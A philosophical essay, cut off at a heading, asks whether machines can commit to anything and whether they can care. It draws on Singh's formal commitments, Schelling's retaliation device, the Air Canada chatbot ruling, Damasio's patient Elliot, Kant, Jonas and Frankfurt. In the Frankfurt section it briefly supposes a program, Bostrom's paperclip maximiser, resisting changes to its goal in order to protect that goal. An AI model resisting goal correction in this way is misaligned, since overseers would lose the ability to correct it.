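*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes the life cycle of such a commitment. The commitment becomes active when the supplier makes its offer, but it is still conditional. If the hospital doesn't pay by Monday, the commitment expires. If the hospital pays, the commitment is "detached", which means the supplier now owes the doses unconditionally. It is then satisfied if the doses arrive in time and violated if they don't. The hospital can also release the supplier from the commitment, and the supplier can cancel it. If the supplier cancels before the hospital pays, the commitment terminates, but cancelling after payment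 is a violation.

Singh adds that a debtor can delegate a commitment, as when the supplier hands the delivery to a courier firm, and a creditor can assign it, as when the hospital passes its claim to a neighbouring clinic. Each commitment also has an organisational context, such as a marketplace or a legal system, which can penalise a debtor who breaks it.

The same promise can fare quite differently under the two definitions:

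| What happens | The program's persistent goal | The supplier's social commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The doses arrive on Thursday | The program drops the goal as achieved | Satisfied |
| A faulty scanner records a delivery that never took place | The program drops the goal as achieved | Violated at noon on Friday |
| A fire destroys the only stock | The program drops the goal as impossible | Violated, perhaps without a penalty |
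| The hospital releases the supplier | The program may drop the goal once it learns of this | Terminated |
| The supplier sells the same doses to two hospitals, expecting one to cancel | The program never has the goal of supplying both | Both commitments hold, and the supplier breaks one if neither hospital cancels |

Singh gives an example like the last row, in which an airline sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane. The airline has a commitment to each of the 120 passengers, but it can't have the goal of getting them all on board. He concludes that commitments can exist "with or without any beliefs or intentions". A friend who promises him a lift to the airport and forgets has violated a commitment, even if the friend's good intentions are beyond doubt. Singh also leaves mental states out for a practical reason. When programs built by different companies deal with each other, they can't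 inspect each other's beliefs, but they can check whether the goods arrived.

According to Singh, the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi bases commitments much more heavily on beliefs, goals and intentions than Singh does. Castelfranchi also thinks that a commitment exists only when the creditor accepts it, because otherwise someone could "commit" to harming another person, and a threat would be a kind of commitment. Singh replies that a merchant's offer is good even while the customer silently considers it, and that a creditor who doesn't want a commitment can ignore it or release the debtor.

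Singh's definition allows a program to be a debtor because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the debtor. How useful this is depends on the context. The marketplace could revoke the program's credentials, but the hospital couldn't recover its money unless the program, or someone behind it, had some. A defender of the thesis could therefore say that Singh has formalized only the record people keep of their commitments. This is partly right, and Singh distinguishes commitments from obligations by saying that only obligations carry a moral connotation. But the hospital's right to complain depends only on what is in the record, so it has that right whether the manager is conscientious, forgetful or dishonest.

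### A device that cannot back down

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party to a conflict can gain power by giving up its freedom to back down. Machines seem better than people at commitment in Schelling's sense.

Suppose a country threatens to retaliate if an enemy attacks. Once the attack has happened, retaliating may only make things worse for everyone, and an enemy who foresees this may not believe the threat. If the enemy would gain 50 from an attack without retaliation and lose 100 from an attack with retaliation, it does better by attacking whenever 50(1 − r) > 100r, where r is the probability of retaliation. So r has to be at least one third to deter the attack, and an enemy who thinks the country's leader has only a 20% chance of retaliating will attack. The country can bring r close to 1 by installing a device that detects attacks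 and retaliates automatically, and telling the enemy about it.

The device binds more firmly than any leader could, but it doesn't care about the enemy, the country it protects, or anything else. If commitment in Schelling's sense were all there was to commitment, the claim that commitment requires care would be false.

But the device lacks much of what the manager has, including the ability to reconsider when there is cause. If a faulty sensor signals an attack that isn't happening, a leader might notice something odd, but the device retaliates. The second Willie has a similar flaw, though an unwanted beer does much less harm. Singh would call the device an example of "regimentation", which means preventing an agent from breaking its commitments. He says regimentation generally makes it unnecessary to describe commitments at all, since they are useful for agents that could break them.

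The device also has no public obligation to the enemy. Its threat fails Searle's condition that the hearer should prefer the act, and the enemy is unlikely to complain if the device breaks down. An ally that the country had promised to protect could complain, but would do so to the government.

A defender of the thesis can therefore reply that the commitment belongs to the people who installed the device. They chose what would trigger it, knew what it would do and made sure the enemy knew too. They adopted the policy much as a physician adopts a standing order, and the device carries it out. This reply seems right for a device this simple. It applies even if the installers later regret what they did, since people often regret promises they are still obliged to keep.

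It works less well once the installers are gone. If a new government wants peace but cannot switch the device off, the device will still retaliate, although nobody in power now adopts the threat. A defender can say that the commitment ended with the old government and only a dangerous mechanism remains. That is consistent, but the defender then concedes that the commitment, in the thesis's sense, was never what deterred the enemy.

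The reply also weakens as programs settle more of the terms. Suppose the supplier's program negotiates a thousand delivery dates a week, and no employee looks at most of them. The supplier owes each of those deliveries, but nobody there adopted any particular one. At most, the employees adopted a policy of honouring whatever the program agreed to. Schelling noticed why a company would accept this. He remarked that the right to be sued, which sounds like a burden, is the power to make a promise, because few people would lend to or trade with someone they couldn't take to court. Only the supplier has that power, not its program.

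### When a chatbot gives its word

Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for an incorrect answer from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The answer was that he could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. He bought his tickets, flew and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that stated the policy correctly.

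In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

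The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. It did not find that the chatbot had promised anything. Singh divides social commitments into practical ones, in which the debtor undertakes to do something, and dialectical ones, in which the debtor stakes a claim that something is true. The chatbot's answer created something like a dialectical commitment about the airline's policy, with the airline as debtor. A misprinted sign at the check-in desk might have led to the same result, so the case is poor evidence that chatbots can commit to anything. But it shows that a program's words can put a company under an obligation that no one there intended.

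Philosophers have asked whether the program itself does anything in such a case. Green and Michel (2022) used the idea of "proxy" speech acts to try to describe what artificial speakers do without crediting them with intentions. They concentrated on assertion and doubted that their approach would work for speech acts generally. It is likely to fail for promising, because on Searle's account the speaker has to intend to bind herself.

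In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two requirements for making an assertion: the speaker's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and others must be able to sanction the speaker. They argue that some language models may meet the first requirement after further training for accuracy, but that current models don't meet the second. They too allow that people can use such a system to make assertions by proxy. On this view, the airline, not the chatbot, made the assertion to Moffatt.

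In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) holds that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to, that this care is a form of respect, and that we ought to respect those who respect us. If a chatbot were a cooperative speaker, its users would therefore owe it respect in return, so anyone who thinks they owe it none has to deny that it is a cooperative speaker.

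An opponent could accept the test and conclude that users do owe chatbots some respect. A stronger objection is that Almotahari describes cooperative speech as an ideal, and many promises fall short of it. The swindler has no respect for the hospital, yet his promise still obligates him. Almotahari's defender could answer that the swindler is at least capable of the respect he withholds, unlike a speaker who could never have it. This answer implies that only a speaker capable of caring can promise, but leaves open whether every promise must involve caring.

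### Whether commitment can be formalized

In Communications of the ACM, Denning and Rousse held that mathematics can formalize inference but no element of first-person commitment. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Cohen and Levesque formalized much of what it takes to stick to a plan, and Singh formalized who owes what to whom, including when an obligation begins and how it ends. Denning and Rousse also say that promises are events in relationships between people and can't be reduced to formulaic sequences of words. Singh could agree. He points out that a price quote from a stockbroker usually reports the last sale, while the same quote from a merchant can be an offer to sell, and that conventions make the difference. He describes these conventions as commitments among the people who follow them.

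A formula for a promise isn't a promise, as Denning and Rousse could reply, but a formula for an inference isn't an inference either. Achilles kept adding premises to his notebook, but writing them down was not the same as drawing the conclusion. If that distinction were a good reason to deny that machines can commit, it would also be a good reason to deny that they can calculate.

So it makes more sense to ask what a program gains by running the formula. A program that runs the formula for persistence does seem to persist. Eva goes back to its unanswered question and gives up on an appointment when the user no longer wants one. Cohen and Galescu claim only that Eva behaves as though it has intentions, not that it really has them. Someone who thinks real persistence requires real intentions can still deny that Eva persists. But Bratman's reasons for persistence, limited resources and the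 need to coordinate, apply to programs as much as to managers.

A program that runs Singh's life cycle can record that it owes the hospital 200 doses, but the record creates no debt unless other people treat it as one. Likewise, the manager's words wouldn't bind her in a society without promises. Programs now mostly create obligations for the companies that use them, as Air Canada's chatbot did. But a legislature could make a program itself a debtor, much as a company is, by giving it its own funds and allowing the hospital to sue it.

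The personal stake may be harder to give a machine. A programmer can subtract 500 points from a program's score whenever a delivery fails, and the program will then choose plans that make failure less likely. The points describe how much weight the program gives to failure, as a commander's points describe how much weight she gives to losing a fighter jet. But if the commander's points are accurate, it is because the loss already matters to her. Nobody has shown that anything matters to the program in this way, and a larger penalty wouldn't show it. A good enough psychology might formalize the commander's stake by describing exactly what she minds and how much, but a program given that description still may not have a stake of its own.

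A narrower version of Denning and Rousse's claim therefore survives: a machine can keep to a plan, and may even owe a debt, without having anything at stake. Whether this is enough to deny it commitment depends on how we interpret the swindler's case. He is under an obligation without caring about the delivery, which suggests that a stake isn't necessary. But he does care about his money and about staying out of prison, and the hospital can use both to make him pay. A defender of the thesis can argue that an obligation binds only someone who cares about something, even if he doesn't care about the promise itself.

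## The argument that commitment requires caring

If obligation depends on care, the connection probably has to do with failure. When the drug supplier's 200 doses don't reach the hospital by noon on Friday, the manager who promised them has failed. When a boulder that has dammed a stream for a century rolls away and the water floods a field, the boulder hasn't failed at anything, because it had nothing at stake. Several philosophers and computer scientists have built on this difference, and their claims fit together into one argument:

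1. To commit to something is to take a stand whose failure counts as one's own.
2. Failure can count for someone only if something matters to them.
3. For something to matter to someone is for them to care about it.
4. Present machines do not care about anything.
5. So present machines do not commit to anything.

Premise 3 mostly explains what "care" means here, and premise 4 is a factual claim about machines that needs its own defence. Most of the difficulty is in the first two premises, because a failure can "count" as the manager's own either because it is attributed to her or because she minds it.

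If counting means attribution, premise 1 is hard to deny but premise 2 is false, since people can attribute failures to a program even if nothing matters to it. If counting means minding, premise 2 is nearly obvious, but premise 1 becomes the much stronger claim that nobody commits to anything unless they would mind failing at it. The conclusion follows only if both premises are about minding, so this stronger claim is the one that needs support.

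### Heidegger and Haugeland on what matters

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger used the word *Sorge*, usually translated as "care", for the basic structure of human existence. Lemelin (2025) writes in *Haugeland's understanding* that this structure has three parts, which correspond to the past, the future and the present. People find themselves in circumstances they inherited, understand themselves in terms of what they might become, and give most of their attention to everyday routines and norms. If the manager took over her father's firm, for example, she might hope to make it the supplier hospitals call first, but spend most of this morning thinking about the van.

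None of these is a feeling. Even if her mood were flat all week, what becomes of her and the firm would still be an open question for her. A missed delivery bears on that question, so Heidegger's account helps explain how a failure can matter to someone who doesn't feel bad about it. But he was describing human existence, and the fact that people have something at stake in this way doesn't show that commitment requires it.

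The American philosopher John Haugeland applied the idea to computers. In *Understanding Natural Language*, a 1979 essay about reading rather than promising, he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes, retells one of his examples. A dog frightened his friend's pet rat, which ran up the leg of her jeans. She sheepishly lowered her jeans in public, pulled out the rat and got a round of applause. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest someone simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating the friend's embarrassment, and that this requires a sense of oneself as someone who can be awkwardly compromised.

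This has probably failed as a prediction about translation programs. Lemelin grants that language models can now handle the kinds of ambiguity that programs in Haugeland's day could not, such as whether the raincoat or the bathtub is wet in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". A model trained on many stories about embarrassed people can presumably also find the German word for "bashful".

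Lemelin replies that care transforms our whole ability to read, rather than being an extra component added to an ability we share with machines. He thinks people and machines therefore do different things with a text. The opposing view is that both read, though in very different ways, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly.

This reply protects Haugeland's claim from any test of performance, since no translation, however good, could count against it. It therefore gives someone who accepts the comparison with aeroplanes little reason to change their mind. Whether the reply helps with commitment depends on whether promising is more like flying or grieving. An aeroplane flies if it stays in the air, but nobody grieves just by saying the right words. Promising seems to fall somewhere in between, because the right words can put a speaker under an obligation, but people still distinguish speakers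 who mean them from those who don't.

Lemelin also draws on Haugeland's later work on Heidegger, in which giving a damn amounts to a capacity to take responsibility. A biologist who takes responsibility in this sense follows the standards of her field and questions results that don't replicate. She is also prepared to conclude that the whole framework she works in has failed, even though she would then have to ask who she is without it.

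Her failure would certainly be her own, but the manager can promise 200 doses without meeting so demanding a condition. If commitment required this much, few people would ever have committed to anything. The argument may also be circular. If giving a damn just is the capacity for responsibility, then it is true by definition that whoever doesn't give a damn can't be responsible, and a doubter learns nothing from it.

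### Novices who blame the rules

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, had a more down-to-earth account of how people come to feel that their failures are their own. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, summarised their model of how adults learn a skill, using driving as one example.

| Stage | What the driver goes by | Emotional involvement |
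|---|---|---|
| Novice | A rule, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 | None in choosing what to do |
| Advanced beginner | A maxim, such as shifting up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | None in choosing what to do |
| Competent | A plan she has chosen, such as attending to her speed on an exit ramp | In the outcome |
| Proficient | A feeling that she is going too fast, after which she works out what to do | In understanding the situation, but not in deciding |
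| Expert | Her foot simply lifts off the accelerator | Throughout |

The important change for the argument comes at the competent stage, well before expertise. A novice whose car stalls can say that nobody gave her adequate rules. A competent driver faces more kinds of situation than anyone could write rules for, so she has to choose what to pay attention to without being sure she has chosen well. If she skids, the result depends partly on her choice, and she feels responsible for it. Dreyfus wrote that competent chess players feel their mistakes in the pit of the stomach. He contrasted them with chess machines, recalling Haugeland's remark that the machines are good at attaining their goal but don't give a damn about winning.

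So people feel most responsible for choices that the rules leave open. A warship commander who finds a range of cost ratios defensible is in much the same position as the competent driver, because she can't blame a formula for the ratio she picks.

Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, though, and people can be responsible before they reach the competent stage. A novice driver who follows a bad rule and hits a cyclist may feel that her instructor is at fault, but she still has to answer for what she did. A nurse on her first day who promises a patient she'll be back in ten minutes and then forgets has broken her word.

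The evidence Dreyfus cites is also about learning. Patricia Benner found that student nurses stopped improving, and eventually burned out, unless they stayed emotionally involved and accepted both the joy of a job well done and remorse for mistakes. Dreyfus added that enthusiasm and the fear of looking foolish don't help, but going back over one's own choices does. Rousse and Scapini, who apply the model to work with AI, want apprenticeships to cultivate care and responsibility. This suggests that people come to care about a line of work gradually, but they can make binding commitments in it from the start.

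Expertise poses a different problem. Dreyfus held that an expert normally doesn't solve problems or even think, but just does what normally works. In an experiment he described, the international chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers read out at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker player. Kaplan still did better than his opponent.

Kaplan probably committed himself when he sat down to play, much as a physician does when she comes on duty. If commitment were instead a conscious act that accompanied each decision, it would seem to vanish just as involvement became complete. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) allowed that experts sometimes deliberate, but about how to see the situation, without calculating.

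### Reckoning, judgment and concern

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasted reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, with judgment. In a passage that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he described judgment as dispassionate thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

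Smith's main addition to the argument is that a system must also care about getting the facts right. He held that a system that takes something to be an object in the world must be able to distinguish being right about it from being wrong, and that the difference must matter to the system. If a warship's software mistakes an airliner for an attacker, its designers can use the error to correct the program, and the navy has good reason to be appalled. Smith thought that the way most computational systems represent the world matters to us but not to them.

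Smith also made it clear that caring needn't involve strong emotion, since he called judgment dispassionate. A judge who is scrupulously fair to both sides cares about the case in Smith's sense. But Smith defined judgment as involving commitment, which leaves open whether commitment involves care.

Denning and Rousse come closer to answering this in their Communications of the ACM column. They argue that people make requests and promises because they are concerned about how things are going, and that people show care by taking stands and sustaining them. The hospital requests the antibiotic because its patients are ill, and the manager's promise takes care of that concern.

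But the concern in this example belongs to the hospital, and the manager could take care of it without sharing it. So the example supports only the weaker claim that promises would not exist if nobody cared about anything. Nobody would then want antibiotics or complain when they didn't arrive. Buying and selling also depend on people's concerns, yet a vending machine that has no concerns can sell a traveller a drink. The sale binds the machine's owner, and Denning and Rousse would probably say the same about a program's promises. They think a language model can keep records of agreements and pass them on to the responsible parties.

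### A man who reasoned well and decided badly

Brain injury offers a rare chance to see how a person who can reason but not feel makes decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described such a patient, whom he called Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was in his thirties when surgeons removed a brain tumour and the frontal lobe tissue it had damaged. Afterwards his intelligence, memory and language were normal or better. When Damasio's colleagues gave him imaginary social problems, he could list plenty of options and foresee their consequences.

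His life still went badly. At work he might spend an afternoon considering whether to sort papers by date or by size. He lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried and divorced again. He talked about all this without distress, and told Damasio that subjects that used to move him no longer did. After one test in which he listed many options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

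Damasio proposed that bodily feelings, acquired through experience, normally steer people away from bad options before they have reasoned about them. *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game for studying patients with prefrontal damage, now called the Iowa gambling task. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and try to win as much as they can. They draw cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some cards also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, but the players aren't told this.

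| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in a typical ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Several, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Several, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Most healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients who, like Elliot, had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the region behind the forehead and above the eyes) kept returning to A and B. Patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played much as healthy people did.

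In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues compared ten healthy players with six of these patients. They measured how much the players' skin sweated and stopped the game at intervals to ask what the players thought was going on. The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to reach for one, before they could say what was wrong with those decks. The patients never sweated in anticipation. Seven of the healthy players eventually worked out which decks were bad, and the other three chose well anyway. Three of the patients worked it out too but went on choosing badly.

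Those three patients look like real examples of people who draw the right conclusion and don't act on it. But later work has challenged the explanation in terms of feelings. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, repeated the game with healthy volunteers and asked much more specific questions, such as how they would rate each deck. When the volunteers chose well, they could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain why. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland saw no need to suppose that unconscious feelings were guiding anyone.

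They tested only healthy people, so their result doesn't explain why the patients chose badly. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered an explanation in 2005. In the original game, the first eight cards of deck B carry no losses, so a player can be $800 ahead before losing $1,250 on the ninth. Players then have to unlearn their early preference for that deck. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks showed their losses early, patients with this kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. Perhaps the patients chose badly more because they struggled to change a habit than because they lacked feeling about the future.

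Elliot's history still suggests that feeling helps people make sensible choices in ordinary life, though one patient can't establish this. The card game provides weaker support than it first seemed to. It also doesn't show that a decision maker needs feelings, because a simple program could do well at it by keeping a running average for each deck and drawing mostly from the best one.

None of these experiments tested commitment, because the players promised nothing and made a new choice with every card. Elliot did make commitments, since he married twice and went into business with a partner. Nobody suggested that his agreements were void because he felt so little about them. He had lost much of his ability to stick to a plan, and feelings may normally help human brains with this, but a program can do it by other means. Elliot's case is slight evidence against premise 1, if it bears on the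 premise at all, because his obligations seem to have remained after he lost most of his ability to care about them. A defender of the premise could reply that he hadn't stopped caring altogether.

### Promises, treaties and duty

The swindler is a clearer counterexample, because his promise binds him even though he doesn't mind failing. If "commit" means "become bound", premise 1 is false in his case.

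The defender can still point to the man's concern for his money and freedom. But suppose he has spent the money, has no family and will die on Saturday. Nothing the hospital could do on Friday evening would matter to him, but he still owes it 200 doses. His obligation doesn't seem to depend on anyone being able to hurt him.

A better reply is that insincere promises work only because most promises are sincere. Immanuel Kant made a similar point in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), using the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he won't. Kant argued that if everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises and it would be impossible to make them. This seems right, but it shows only that the practice of promising needs many sincere people, not that everyone who makes a promise must be sincere.

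Someone could also say that the swindler is bound because he is capable of caring about his word, even though he doesn't. But a three-year-old who promises the hospital 200 doses cares intensely about many things, perhaps including the promise, and still owes the hospital nothing, because she doesn't understand what she has said. So caring isn't enough for commitment, and perhaps the swindler can be held to his word because he understands it. A defender can answer that commitment requires both understanding and the capacity to care, but then has to explain what that capacity adds.

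Companies and states pose a different difficulty, because they make contracts and treaties without having feelings. England and Portugal signed a treaty of alliance in 1373. Its negotiators had been dead for more than five centuries when Winston Churchill's government invoked it in 1943 to ask for the use of bases in the Azores, and Portugal agreed.

The natural reply is that people did the caring. Churchill wanted to protect Atlantic shipping, the Portuguese government wanted to stay out of the war, and officials in both countries thought it important to honour old agreements. Without such people, the treaty would have had no effect. But anyone who replies this way gives up the idea that whatever owes something must itself care. Portugal owed something to Britain, while the people who cared about it were Portuguese officials, who were replaced over time.

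Alternatively, one could say that states and companies do care, because they defend their interests and try to survive. But that makes caring a matter of behaviour, and it is then harder to deny that a machine could do it. A defender of the argument would be safer saying that organisations commit only through their members. A program could then commit in the same way, through the people behind it, which is roughly what Winograd and Flores meant when they wrote that a computer can convey its designers' commitments. This leaves open whether organisations are a good model for machines with fewer people behind them.

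Kant also gave the best-known example of a person who acts well without warmth. In the *Groundwork*, he imagined a man whose own sorrows have extinguished all his sympathy for others, but who still helps people in need because it is his duty. Kant thought the man's help had genuine moral worth only when he acted from duty alone. A manager like him might feel nothing for the patients or the hospital and deliver the antibiotic solely because she promised to.

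She would be a counterexample to the argument if caring meant sympathy, but her duty clearly matters to her. Kant himself described respect for the moral law as a feeling, though one that reason produces. She would presumably reproach herself if she broke her word, and that is enough for the failure to count for her in the sense premise 1 requires.

This reply risks making premise 3 trivial. If whatever moves someone to act is something they care about, then any program with a goal cares too. Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine that converts the planet into paperclips, would care more deeply than anyone alive. Rousse uses it as an example of a machine that doesn't care. He describes it as relentless in pursuing its goal but impervious to the question of why the goal matters, or for whose sake it should pursue it.

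The dutiful manager can ask that question, and can say why keeping promises matters. This gives the defender a way to separate caring from merely pursuing a goal, but it sets a high standard, since many people care about a football team without being able to say why it matters. It may be better to say that someone who cares about a goal would lose something by failing, even if she can't explain what. It would still be difficult to say what it takes for a machine to lose something.

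### What the caring has to be about

These cases are easier to sort out if we separate the things a person might care about. Someone who promises a hospital antibiotics might care whether the patients get them. She might care about the hospital, as the party relying on her. She might also care about being someone who keeps her word, in other people's eyes or her own.

| Who promises the doses | Cares about the outcome | Cares about the hospital | Cares about own standing |
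|---|---|---|---|
| A conscientious manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A retiring owner who pities the patients and despises the hospital | Yes | No | No |
| An old friend of the hospital who thinks the drug is useless | No | Yes | No |
| A dealer who wants a reputation for reliability | Only as a means | No | Yes |
| Kant's dutiful person | Only as her duty | Only as her duty | Yes, in her own eyes |
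| The swindler | No | No | No |

All six are bound to deliver. The first five also bind themselves sincerely, though for very different reasons, and no single column explains why. The dealer, for instance, cares about the hospital only for its use to him, but if he would be ashamed to miss the deadline, few people would say he didn't mean his promise. Rousse and Dreyfus describe something similar in learners, who at first tend to treat the other people in a situation, such as a patient's family, as just another fact to take into account. A nurse at that stage can sincerely promise to follow the doctor's instructions because she wants to do well.

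So premise 1 is false as an account of being bound. It is much more plausible as an account of binding oneself sincerely, though it still needs some defence. On Searle's account, a sincere speaker need only intend to do what she says, so someone could hold that sincerity does not require caring.

The best answer to this compares a promise with a forecast. Suppose the manager's van breaks down on Friday. If she had only forecast that the doses would arrive, she would have been wrong, and it would be sensible to forecast more cautiously. But she promised, so she has also let the hospital down. If she lowered her estimate of the van's reliability and saw nothing else to regret or put right, the hospital would reasonably wonder whether she had ever understood her words as a promise. Rousse similarly writes that a promise is "not a piece of information" but a way of bringing about a future together.

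An opponent can reply that a program could do everything the hospital wants from the manager: apologise, refund the money and hire another van. This is true, and for many purposes the hospital may not need more. The defender has to say that these actions express regret when the manager does them and only imitate it when the program does. People who think sincerity is only intending, persisting and making amends will not accept this, and neither Elliot nor the card game gives them a reason to.

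A severely depressed manager is a harder case because she is less simple than the program but may be just as indifferent. She promises the doses and delivers them out of habit, though she says nothing matters to her any more. Calling her promise insincere would be harsh. Perhaps she still cares a little about keeping her word, and getting up to load the van shows it. Or perhaps she was sincere because she is still capable of caring about her word. The second explanation loosens the requirement from caring at the time to being able to care.

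With that adjustment, the most defensible version of the argument is that an agent can bind itself sincerely only if it can care, so that breaking its word could be a loss to it in the outcome, in its relation to the other party or in its own standing. If present machines cannot care, they never bind themselves sincerely. They could still be bound, as a state is bound by a treaty that none of its living officials signed.

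Being unable to promise sincerely also doesn't by itself excuse anyone. The swindler's promise was insincere from the start, and he has more to answer for than anyone else in the table. A defender of the argument who wants to conclude that a machine can't be responsible would have to show that answering for a broken promise requires the capacity to care, which the swindler has but doesn't use.

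## Whether a machine could care

Whether present machines care about anything depends on what caring is. The drug supplier's program, for example, loses points whenever a delivery fails. One person might say it doesn't care, because it has no needs or because it doesn't endorse its goal. Another might say it does care, if it reliably puts deliveries ahead of other things. They could agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether it cares.

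### Having needs

The philosopher Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's, traced caring back to metabolism in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but a living cell must keep taking in matter and energy to rebuild itself, or it dies. Because the cell's existence depends on what it does, some things are good for it and others are bad. Jonas believed concern for oneself begins here, long before anything like thought.

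Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), using the example of bacteria that swim towards sugar. The sugar is food because the bacteria need it to keep themselves going, not because of anything in its chemistry.

In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful because it uses feedback to correct its course. Jonas replied that the torpedo serves a purpose but has none of its own. A machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism has to keep running to exist. The supplier could turn its delivery program off for a month without harming it, and losing points doesn't bring the program closer to destruction.

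Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, the neurologist who described Elliot, proposed building machines that would have something to lose. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they noted that engineers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and asked whose goals these are. They wanted to give a machine the overriding goal of preserving itself through homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep their internal conditions within the range they need to survive. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives temperature and chemical balance as examples.

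Man and Damasio would use soft materials full of sensors, so that a tear or too much pressure registers as a change in the machine's own condition. The machine would also learn what tends to come before such changes. If a warehouse robot of this kind tore its skin on a broken shelf, it should slow down near broken shelves afterwards, without being given a rule about shelves. Man and Damasio think the signals guiding it would be an artificial equivalent of feeling.

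A machine could care in this sense only if its condition would deteriorate unless it acted, and if its behaviour depended on how close it was to breaking down. A robot's interrupting its work to deal with a kind of damage nobody had prepared it for would be evidence of such care. If the robot behaved the same after engineers disconnected its damage sensors, that would be evidence against it.

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but few people think it cares about this. Jonas could explain this by the fact that a flat battery doesn't destroy the vacuum cleaner, which works again as soon as someone charges it. Man and Damasio's robot would be more fragile, but it wouldn't make its own skin and motors as a cell makes its own parts. Its owner could also copy its software into a new body. So it might have feelings by Man and Damasio's standard without having needs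 by Jonas's.

Language models have no needs by either standard. But Jonas's account doesn't easily explain much of what people care about. The manager's concern for the hospital's patients does nothing to keep her alive, and some people die for what they care about. Jonas and Thompson can say that such concerns grew out of the struggle to survive. That history is plausible, but it doesn't show that something with a different history couldn't care.

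### Standing behind an aim

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt located caring in the will. In *The importance of what we care about* (1982), he described a person who cares about something as invested in it, so that she gains or loses depending on how it fares. Rousse, in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, quotes Frankfurt's remark that desire has "no inherent persistence", whereas someone who cares necessarily thinks of herself as having a future.

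In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt returned to the difference between wanting something and caring about it. Someone may want to go to a concert and still give it up without regret when a friend needs help. If she cared about going, she would mind missing it, and if her desire to go began to fade, she would try to keep it alive.

In a 1971 essay, Frankfurt compared different kinds of drug addict. One wants the drug but also wants this desire not to control what he does. Another, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, follows his strongest desire and has no view about which one he should follow. The supplier's program seems to be a wanton. If a programmer changed the penalty for a failed delivery into a reward, the program would start sabotaging deliveries without reluctance. A conscientious manager, by contrast, would probably refuse a pill that made her indifferent to the patients.

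Some programs might resist having their goals changed, but they could do so without caring about those goals. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would protect its goal only because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. To care in Frankfurt's sense, it would have to identify with its desire for paperclips, not just find the desire useful. It wouldn't have to show that paperclips are worth making, because Frankfurt held that things become important to people through their caring about them. So Rousse's complaint that the maximiser can't ask why its goal matters is less damaging on Frankfurt's account.

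Frankfurt thought that even love is mainly a matter of the will, so in principle a machine without feelings might care. But he also thought that someone who cares about a thing is worse off when it is harmed. A torpedo that misses its target has failed in its aim, but it is hardly worse off, since hitting the target would have destroyed it. If a machine can be worse off only by feeling worse, Frankfurt's account requires feeling after all. If the failure of the machine's own aim is enough, we need some other way to distinguish a machine that suffers a loss from one that, like the torpedo, only misses its target.

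A machine that cared in this sense would need a memory connecting one occasion with the next, aims about its own aims, and a tendency to correct itself when it drifts. Returning to the same concern for months without reminders and trying to make up for its lapses would be evidence that it cared. If a sentence of instructions could replace one concern with another, that would be evidence against it.

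Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether four language models describe themselves consistently. They gave the models a 42-item questionnaire about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, then repeated it with irrelevant changes, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word or telling the model to dislike cats. The answers generally changed, although some narrower patterns stayed consistent. If a person's account of their purpose in life changed for reasons like these, they would not seem to stand behind it.

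### Preference, sacrifice and attention

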